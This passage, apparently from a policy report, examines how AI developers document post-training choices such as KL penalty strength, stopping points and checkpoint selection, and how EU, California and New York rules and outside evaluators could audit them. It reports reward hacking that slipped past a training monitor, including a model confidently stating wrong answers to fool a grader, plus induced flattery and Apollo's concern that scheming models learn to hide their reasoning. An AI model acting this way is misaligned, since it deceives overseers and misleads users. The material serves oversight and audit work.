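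Redwood suggests that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Redwood acknowledges that this is speculation, but it fits the facts Anthropic has published. If it is right, a form of optimization pressure reached three released or partly released models without anyone having decided to apply it.

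Anthropic checked its monitoring of training and published where it failed. In a test on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitor caught about 90 percent of the hacks often enough to flag a severe issue. The hacks it missed included one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. Anthropic also admits that its review of training tasks before a run did not catch every faulty task in time. Its competitors are rarely this candid about training mistakes in their published documents, and it would be unfair to hold that candor against Anthropic when comparing it with a company that has reported nothing.

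### Reasons for publishing so little

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Anthropic gives similar reasons for redactions in its risk update. It removes information that could make misuse more likely, and commercially sensitive information when the public benefit would not justify releasing it. The redaction notes in the passages on training tasks, overfitting to alignment tests and hidden reasoning all cite intellectual property.

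Competition is a serious reason for withholding some facts. If a company has spent heavily to find out how long a large reinforcement learning run keeps improving the model, publishing the answer would give it to rivals. Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding β, because the right value depends on the reward and a competent rival would run its own sweep anyway. DeepSeek published its coefficient and step counts for R1 but not its training data, which suggests that it saw more commercial value in the data. The Olmo team is a less useful comparison, because it works for a nonprofit research institute whose purpose includes publishing.

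A rival would probably gain little from learning that a company compared 12 candidate models, or which vice president chose among them.

The risk of misuse is an even weaker explanation for the gaps in the table. Someone who wants to misuse a closed model cannot retrain it, so knowing its β or the length of its training run would hardly help them. Releasing a model's weights is far riskier, because anyone can then train the model further to remove its safeguards. Misuse is a better reason to withhold the details of weapons-related tests or the exact weaknesses of a monitor. Yet Anthropic published several weaknesses of its training monitor, presumably because it judged that outsiders needed them to assess its claims.

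A third possible reason is that the numbers mean little on their own, which is true of β and step counts reported without details of the setup. Open developers publish those details, and often the code. The objection hardly applies to the other facts in the table. Readers can use the number of candidates to judge how far to discount the winning score for luck, and they can understand a plainly worded stopping rule or the name of the body that approved a release without further explanation.

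The risk of criticism also gives companies a reason not to disclose errors, though they are less likely to put this reason in writing. Anthropic's report of the 8 percent error led to a blog post with "inadequate processes" in its title, even though the post's author thanked the company for its openness and encouraged it to continue. A company that never looked for the same error would have had nothing to report and would have avoided that criticism.

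None of these reasons requires keeping the information from everyone. Anthropic gave an internal stress-testing team and its wider technical staff access to the redacted parts of its risk update, and promised access to some external reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate, so people who know what was removed can object. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the public still depends on their judgment.

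## What the law requires developers to record

The law requires large developers to record some of the information missing from their model cards, although the public can read very little of it. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European rules cover the training process, while the two state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

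To compare them, suppose a large company that offers a chatbot in Europe and the United States trains a new version with the same data and reward model as the last one. It halves the KL coefficient, from 0.05 to 0.025, and releases the checkpoint from step 1,500 instead of step 1,000. If the reward model scores a flattering answer 0.1 points above a frank one, and the reference model flatters 20 percent of the time, the optimal policy flatters about 65 percent of the time under the old coefficient and about 93 percent under the new one. A real run may not get that far, but the extra 500 steps bring it closer. Scores on tests of math, coding and dangerous capabilities hardly change.

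### The EU's technical documentation

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, to document how they trained, tested and evaluated a model, and to keep the documentation up to date. They must hand it over only if national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, request it. Article 53 requires them to publish only a summary of the training content.

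Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, companies must document their "key design choices" and the reasons for them, the training time, what they optimized the model for and, where applicable, the relevance of "the different parameters". Companies that provide the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also describe in detail any alignment or fine-tuning they used to adapt the model.

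Neither Article 53 nor Annex XI mentions KL coefficients, stopping points or checkpoints, so the imaginary update has to fit under one of these general phrases. In the passage on training, "parameters" more plausibly means settings such as β, because nobody could explain the relevance of each of several hundred billion numbers inside a model. Annex XI does use the word in that more usual sense, for the numbers themselves, where it requires developers to state how many there are. A full account of what the model is optimized for would also include β, which is part of the training objective.

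A company could read the same phrases much more narrowly. It could write that the model is optimized to give helpful and harmless answers. Neither text defines "key", so the company could also decide that halving β was not a "key" choice.

The general wording has the advantage of covering recipes without a KL penalty, since developers can easily describe dropping the penalty as a design choice. If the law required only β, regulators would learn little about those recipes. The Commission can also amend Annex XI as technology develops, so it could add specific settings later without a new law.

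Open models are exempt from this documentation if they have a suitable license, published parameters and no systemic risk. The exemption may well cover Olmo 3, whose developers have published most of this information anyway.

### The form that companies fill in

Most large Western developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with the law. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

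| Document under the Code | Who receives it | When | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training entries in the Model Documentation Form | AI Office and national authorities | On request | No, but the Code encourages companies to consider publishing |
| Entries for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Without a request | No, with the same encouragement |
| Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | Normally by release | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
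| Records of key decisions about systemic risk | AI Office | On request | No |

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry where companies describe the main stages of training, the key design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for and the relevance of different parameters, in a recommended 400 words. In a second entry, "Decision rationale", they explain how and why they made the key design choices, in a recommended 200 words.

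The form's sample answer describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data. The drafters evidently thought the length of post-training was worth recording. But the sample doesn't include the reason for stopping after ten passes or the regularization strength, β, so a company that copied its level of detail would leave both out.

How much an inspector could learn from the form about the imaginary update depends on what the company wrote the first time. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out a duty to update the documentation after relevant changes, including new versions of a model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. If the first form gave β as 0.05, the second should give 0.025, and an inspector could compare the two.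 But the company could leave the form unchanged if it had mentioned only "a penalty for drift", since that would be true of both versions.

The later checkpoint would be even harder to spot. The rationale entry covers choices made "in model training", and a company could argue that it chose the checkpoint after training. The form has no entry for the number of candidates. The company does enter the training time in days, but one significant figure is enough, and the company describes which period it measured. If all the training took 82 days and the extra 500 steps took two more, both totals round to 80 days.

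The AI Office can request additional information that it needs for its work, so it could ask for β and a list of checkpoints. But it must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and an official who had seen two identical descriptions would have little reason to suspect a change.

### Reports on systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company also submits a Model Report to the AI Office, without being asked, by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report is unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

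The Model Report gives a high-level description of how the company trained the model, the differences between its versions, and the results of evaluations relevant to systemic risk. The company must also justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed. That description is close to a record of who approved the release, which model cards almost entirely omit. But the company can describe the process without naming the people involved, and the description covers the decision to accept the risks, not the choice of one checkpoint over another.

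A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for considering the systemic risks acceptable no longer holds. One example in the Code is further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities or propensities (its behavioral tendencies). The imaginary update partly fits this example, since the model received more post-training and flattery is a propensity. But the company must update the report only if the extra flattery undermines its justification.

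The Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Flattery fits the last one poorly, because the Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. If flattery counts as such a risk, a large rise in it could require an update, and the company would have to finish a full risk assessment before releasing the new version.

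The company could also argue that the new version is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, which would free it from publishing a summary of the Model Report and arranging independent evaluations. To qualify, the new version must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The company must also know of no difference between the versions that could foreseeably raise the risk. A company that had never measured flattery would not know if the versions differed in that respect. OpenAI was in roughly that position in April 2025, when its launch review had no sycophancy evaluation.

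What the company must report also depends on whether it classifies its KL penalty as a safety measure. The Code requires a detailed description of every safety mitigation, and its examples include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. If the company had listed the penalty as a mitigation, it would have to report halving it. This duty would not apply if the company treated β as an ordinary training setting.

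Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, but they need not compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. An account a company compiles after a harmful release is weaker evidence than a dated note written when someone changed β.

Companies can meet the Code's requirements on responsibility by making one senior executive, such as the head of research, responsible for managing systemic risks and having another monitor that work. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. The Code allows other arrangements too. OpenAI seems to lack a similar separation if its head of safety works under its research leaders.

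If the update harmed someone, the change might be disclosed later. A signatory has to report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days. The final report must analyze what contributed to the model's harmful outputs, and the Code gives the user's inputs and failed safety measures as examples. A halved β could reasonably count as another factor, but the company would first have to recognize the connection.

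### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if discussions are not enough.

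Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have more time than newer ones, because the AI Office can enforce the rules on them only from August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the business federation FEDIL. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks every passage the amendments changed, shows no changes to that article. The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office can therefore examine both a chatbot of this kind and the training of the model behind it.

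An employee's report could give the AI Office a reason to ask about β. People who work with model providers can report possible violations through a secure online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the AI Office keeps the reports confidential. The Code mentions not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than a separate promise not to retaliate.

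### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a longer reinforcement learning run could bring a developer under the law. However, the law does not require the developer to report the run's length. Most of the heavier duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

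*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish a transparency report or a system card containing the same information. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summarize the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not have to describe the training method, so a system card that covers post-training in one sentence, as Anthropic's recent card does, can comply fully.

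The company also has a large say in whether the imaginary update needs a report at all. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A company that judged modifications by scores on dangerous capabilities could conclude that this update was not substantial. Even if the company published a report, it would not have to mention β or the checkpoint.

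The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most harm from flattery. It covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among ChatGPT users were separate cases, so they would not qualify even if there had been many more.

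New York's law closely follows California's. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law doesn't cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The table compares the main duties.

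| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | How the company approaches ten subjects | "In detail", how it handles the same ten |
| Transparency report | By release of a new or substantially modified model | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
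| Unredacted originals of published documents | Kept for five years | Kept for five years |

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. In New York they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt these documents from public records laws.

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years. It identifies the company's owners, addresses and contact people but includes nothing about training. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act's phrase "in detail" might lead to fuller frameworks than California's law does, but both laws list the same ten subjects, and none of them is how a company sets β or picks a checkpoint. New York's law, like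 California's, could therefore leave little record of the imaginary update.

California and New York differ more on whistleblowers. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's attorney general can pass employees' reports to lawmakers or other agencies, and from 2027 must publish an anonymized annual summary of them. Because the law is about catastrophic risk, an engineer worried only that a model flatters users would probably have a weaker claim to protection than one worried about loss of control. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers but leaves protections in other laws in place.

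Congress could override both state laws. Anthropic has urged it not to do so without a federal system at least as strict as the strongest measures the company proposes. Both states already let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved for that purpose.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI interpret their duties

Both companies have written compliance frameworks to satisfy these laws and kept their older voluntary policies. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework grew out of practices the company had followed for years.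 It also argued that a federal law should avoid locking in "specific technical approaches", an argument that would presumably apply against a requirement to report β.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The new document is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It doesn't define a "substantially modified" model. The closest passage describes lighter evaluations that the company "may from time to time" run, such as when it releases an updated model, to see whether it needs more safeguards or a new Model Report.

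OpenAI's wording is also narrower than the Code's about when a new report is needed, the point that matters most for the imaginary update. A signatory to the Code normally sends the AI Office a new report on its most capable models every six months, but can skip it if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed (affordances include the tools a model can use). OpenAI writes that it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and does not mention propensities or affordances. Similarly, its example of a change that would require an earlier update is one in which "capabilities materially change through further post-training". Under this wording, OpenAI would not consider an update necessary for a model that became much more flattering but no better at hacking or biology, because only its propensities would have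 changed.

This may be only loose drafting. The public document is a summary, and the AI Office has access to the full framework. As a signatory, OpenAI is also still bound by the Code's wording. But an employee who followed the public version literally could release the imaginary update without a new Model Report.

OpenAI's framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the entity legally responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the official provider of the company's most advanced models in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework does not require anyone to tell them if an engineer halves β.

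## Proposals for recording and auditing the decisions

A company can obey these laws without disclosing why it halved β or released a later checkpoint. Researchers have proposed fuller records, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators who could in principle check such records. Most of the proposals deal with data, rewards and risks, and readers have to infer whether they cover the three optimization decisions.

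### What each proposal would put on record

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. They thought a series of model cards would not be enough, because a card leaves out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, and what evidence would change their minds.

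The template has 26 entries in six parts. In one entry, developers explain whether they scaled several terms to make a single objective and how they chose the scaling. β is one such scale, so a careful developer would include it. Another entry covers metrics that the designers used to tune the system but left out of the reward, which would include the tests a team used to end a run or pick a checkpoint. But no entry names any of the three decisions, so a less careful developer could complete the template without mentioning them.

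The most useful part of a Reward Report is the changelog, where developers record each update, its date and what prompted it. For BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, Gilbert and colleagues also wanted to know which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. Georgetown Law was still asking similar questions about GPT-4o in 2025. Users, engineers and other affected people could hold the designers to what they had written in a Reward Report, but would have no independent way to verify it.

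*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists details that companies could disclose to help reveal risks in this kind of training. Companies would describe how they selected and trained their raters, chose the examples to rate, and checked that ratings were consistent. They would also report the reward model's loss function, how the reward model handled disagreement between raters, and how both it and the finished model performed under adversarial testing.

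A list like this could help an auditor spot a reward model that had learned to favor long answers. As written, its entries don't cover how long the company trained against that reward model, how strongly it penalized drift, or how many versions it compared. This is a gap because Gao and colleagues had measured over-optimization the year before. But the researchers presented the list as a start and encouraged others to extend it. They also suggested that companies could give sensitive details to auditors privately.

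An auditor needs the right kind of access to check any of this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's parameters and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company developed the model, including code, training data, internal test results and hyperparameters, which are settings such as β and the number of steps.

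Outside-the-box access matters most for auditing optimization decisions, because even an auditor with every parameter of the released model couldn't tell how many other versions the company discarded.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, because it gives auditors concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is a good argument for flattery, since an outsider with a few hundred prompts could have measured how much HH flattered people without knowing anything about its training. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box tests also wouldn't explain why HH flattered people, which OpenAI needed to know before its next update.

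Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is the proposal that most directly addresses the decisions themselves. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, wants outsiders to examine all of post-training. It is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection in the final checkpoint if it is careful about when it schemes and nobody understands its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might hide its scheming less skillfully, so evaluators could see a tendency that later training hid.

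Apollo describes three levels of review. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test versions of the model saved during the training run. In data inspections, they examine the training examples, rewards and transcripts. In a process review, the developer hands over a log of its decisions during the run, including what staff observed each time and how they responded.

The log is meant to show the combined effect of repeated repairs. A team might notice alarming reasoning, train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, then find more alarming reasoning and do the same again. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough rounds the team has more or less trained the model to hide its reasoning. An auditor who saw only the final dataset could easily miss this.

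| Proposal | Stopping point | Regularization strength | Checkpoint selection | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reports | Implied | Implied | Implied | Users and other affected people |
| *Open Problems* list | Not named | Not named | Not named | The public or private auditors |
| Outside-the-box access | Implied | Implied | Implied | Auditors |
| Training-run assessments | Implied | Implied | Implied | Independent evaluators |

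Even Apollo's log would miss some ordinary decisions, because its entries record responses to something staff noticed, such as an unstable run or a worrying test result. A team that set β too low at the start, saw nothing wrong and stopped on schedule might have nothing to enter.

### Checking that a record is true

Suppose the company behind the imaginary update recorded that β stayed at 0.05, but actually cut it to 0.025 for the last 500 of the run's 1,500 steps. The company saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which divides the run into 30 segments.

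The easiest check is arithmetic on the logs. In many implementations, a full log contains the reward model's score for an answer, the answer's measured divergence and the total after the penalty. If the score was 2.0, the divergence 12 and the total 1.4, then the penalty coefficient β was (2.0 − 1.4)/12, or 0.05. If β had been 0.025, the total would have been 1.7.

If the company keeps its checkpoints, the auditor can sample answers from the one at step 1,500, measure how far it has drifted from the reference model, and compare the result with the log. The auditor can also test the checkpoints the company passed over to see whether an earlier one flattered people less.

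Keeping the checkpoints costs little compared with training. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 30 checkpoints need about 1.9 terabytes. To resume training from any of them, the company also has to keep the optimizer state, which can raise the total to about 13 terabytes. Security is a bigger concern than storage, because each checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal, and the early ones may lack the released model's safeguards. Checkpoints also don't record why the company made its decisions, and a dishonest company could edit its logs to match its account.

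Re-running part of the training can expose edited logs. The auditor picks a segment at random, loads the checkpoint from its start, repeats the segment's 50 updates with the recorded settings, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the company lied about 10 of the 30 segments, an auditor who re-runs three has about a 72 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it lied about only one segment, the chance is 10 percent. The company must hand over its records before the auditor chooses the segments. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for just those three.

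Repeating three of 30 segments means rerunning a tenth of the training run. At the 1,000 seconds per step that the Olmo team reported, this would take about 42 hours on the same hardware. The auditor can save much of that time by reusing the logged answers and checking that the saved model would plausibly have written them, since writing answers is usually the slow part.

The two results will not match exactly even if the company is honest. Processors round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, and small differences grow over many updates. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, which also leaves room for small lies. Few outsiders have the equipment to run this check alone. OpenAI has had outsiders review its methods when they lacked the infrastructure to repeat its experiments. An auditor could borrow the company's processors, but would then have to trust that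 nobody had tampered with them.

Cryptographic commitments let an auditor detect whether a company has changed its records. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different one. The company computes the fingerprint of its log each day and sends it to the auditor, who learns nothing about the contents. If there is a dispute a year later, the company produces the log and the auditor computes the fingerprint again. If the company has replaced 0.025 with 0.05 in the meantime, the two fingerprints won't match.

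The company should add a long random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, a rival who obtained the fingerprint of "β = 0.05" could find the value by trying a few hundred likely ones. If the company arranges the fingerprints in a tree, it can reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the original log without showing the rest. The proof requires about 11 additional fingerprints for a log of 1,500 entries.

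Commitments are easy to make, but they prove only that a record existed by a certain date, not that it was accurate. They also can't show that the company disclosed every run. It could train 20 models, commit to each log separately and later produce only the log of the model it chose. The auditor could guard against this by requiring a numbered list of runs and comparing it with the company's processor use. If the company had 720,000 processor-hours available and its declared runs and other work account for 600,000, it should explain the remaining 120,000.

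None of these methods can establish why a person made a decision. An engineer who stopped a run because a deadline was close can write that scores had leveled off, and the log may show that they had. A rule written before the run is better evidence, because auditors can see whether the engineer departed from it, whatever reason the engineer gives.

### What a record could look like

The following record is an illustration for an invented run at an invented company.

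| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Run | Reinforcement learning for version 4 of a chat model, begun March 2 |
| Reward | Learned reward model, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's answers |
| Penalty | β = 0.05, with the divergence added up over each answer's tokens and measured from the fine-tuned model of February 20 |
| Stopping rule, set March 1 | Stop at step 1,200, or sooner if flattery exceeds 15 percent on two tests in a row. Test every 100 steps on 1,000 prompts. The reference model scores 12 percent. |
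| Selection rule, set March 1 | Release the candidate with the best coding score among those with no more than 15 percent flattery |
| Deviation | Flattery reached 16 percent at step 900 and 17 percent at step 1,000, so the rule required a stop. The post-training lead continued to step 1,200 because coding scores were still rising. |
| Candidates compared | Four, with scores in the next table |
| Choice | The average of the checkpoints from steps 800 and 1,200 |
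| Held-out test of the choice | 15.2 percent flattery on 4,000 new prompts |
| Dissent, March 19 | An evaluation engineer objects that the new result is over the limit and recommends step 800 |
| Approver, March 20 | The head of product approves the release, judging the excess too small to matter |

| Invented candidate | Coding tests passed | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 800 | 61% | 13% |
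| Step 1,000 | 63% | 17% |
| Step 1,200 | 66% | 19% |
| Average of steps 800 and 1,200 | 65% | 14% |

An auditor could see within a few minutes that the company departed from its own rules twice, though the departures may have been reasonable. With 1,000 prompts, a 14 percent result has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the winning candidate could easily have passed the first test by luck. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the held-out result of 15.2 percent doesn't establish that the true rate is above the limit.

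The disagreement is about whether four more points on coding are worth about two more points of flattery. No test can settle that, but the record shows who made the decision and who objected. The auditor might also notice that both people who approved a departure had an interest in releasing the model on time.

Software could fill in most of the settings and scores, so staff would only have to write the rules, the reasons and the dissent. Outsiders could have learned most of what they wanted to know about HH even from a record this short.

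### What outside evaluators can see now

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. These assessors could see how several versions behaved, but that alone would not tell them why OpenAI preferred one.

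The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments in which outsiders test a company's safety conclusions using their own methods. Such tests can show that a conclusion is wrong without revealing anything about the training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

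Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR had earlier read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026).

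Even a narrow right to redact can remove much of the evidence from an assessment. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An assessment of training decisions could meet the same objection, since a good stopping rule is also engineering knowledge.

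OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table covers the three arrangements with the clearest public terms.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access relevant to training | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like access | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Models, training records and monitoring information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
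| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Selected alignment evaluations, transcripts from past training runs, and safety-case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid assessment of OpenAI's alignment evaluations by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may learn whether a test that guided a training decision was any good, even if it never sees the decision.

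The first of four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Answering it requires examining what the rewards encourage, and probably how the model changed over the run, but not necessarily finding out who set β or why a team preferred one checkpoint.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the pilot's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI took the assignment to cover only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. If Meinke is right, Apollo could inspect that part thoroughly and still not know whether OpenAI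 had trained other versions, or what happened to the model before and after that part of its training.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope. It is clearer that the program falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman pledged to independent evaluators in September. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI may well have met its separate commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement on advanced AI. He was still glad that OpenAI had picked four credible partners without being forced to do this.

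Short visits make decisions hard to audit, because an evaluator who arrives for six weeks between two major runs will have to reconstruct every choice from documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

Companies would also help by making claims that evaluators could test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Logs could falsify a specific claim such as "We compared four candidates and followed the stopping rule we wrote on March 1", but not a vague one such as "We trained the model carefully".

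### Proposed laws and shared thresholds

Companies have agreed to all this voluntarily and could withdraw. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would require some of it. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to slow development at the frontier.

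Under the outline, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find a fault before the model could pass it on to its successor, though it would not shorten any training run.

The power over training goes further than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress a few weeks earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

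Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. AI companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator hoping for repeat business might still hesitate to upset a client. As in California, excessive flattery would not count as such a risk. Embedded evaluators with wider access might notice it, but the bill would give the government no power to act on it.

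Anthropic has begun to follow part of Amodei's outline on its own. EconoTimes reports that the company has delayed its next frontier pre-training run until at least January 2027 and set a 14-day interval before newly trained frontier models can assist its research. The interval is much shorter than 60 days, though a company acting alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting.

Congress may not adopt any of these proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Lawmakers also have their own ideas, including a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

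OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds would in practice create an industry-wide stopping rule. A company near a threshold would have to halt or slow its training until it had evidence that its safeguards worked, even if scores were still rising and users were happy.

A threshold based on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI has suggested, would restrain pre-training much more than reinforcement learning. Pre-training directly improves a model's predictions, while reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming or hacking even if its predictions of ordinary text stay the same or get slightly worse. A company could pause pre-training just below the limit and keep adding ability through post-training, so the agreement would also need tests of what the finished model can do. One advantage of perplexity is that companies can report it regularly,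 and Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release of its own figures over time an excellent sign.

Amodei's outline and the shared thresholds, like the companies' own frameworks, would not stop a company from over-optimizing a chatbot that is well below every capability limit.

### Secrecy, paperwork, gaming and delay

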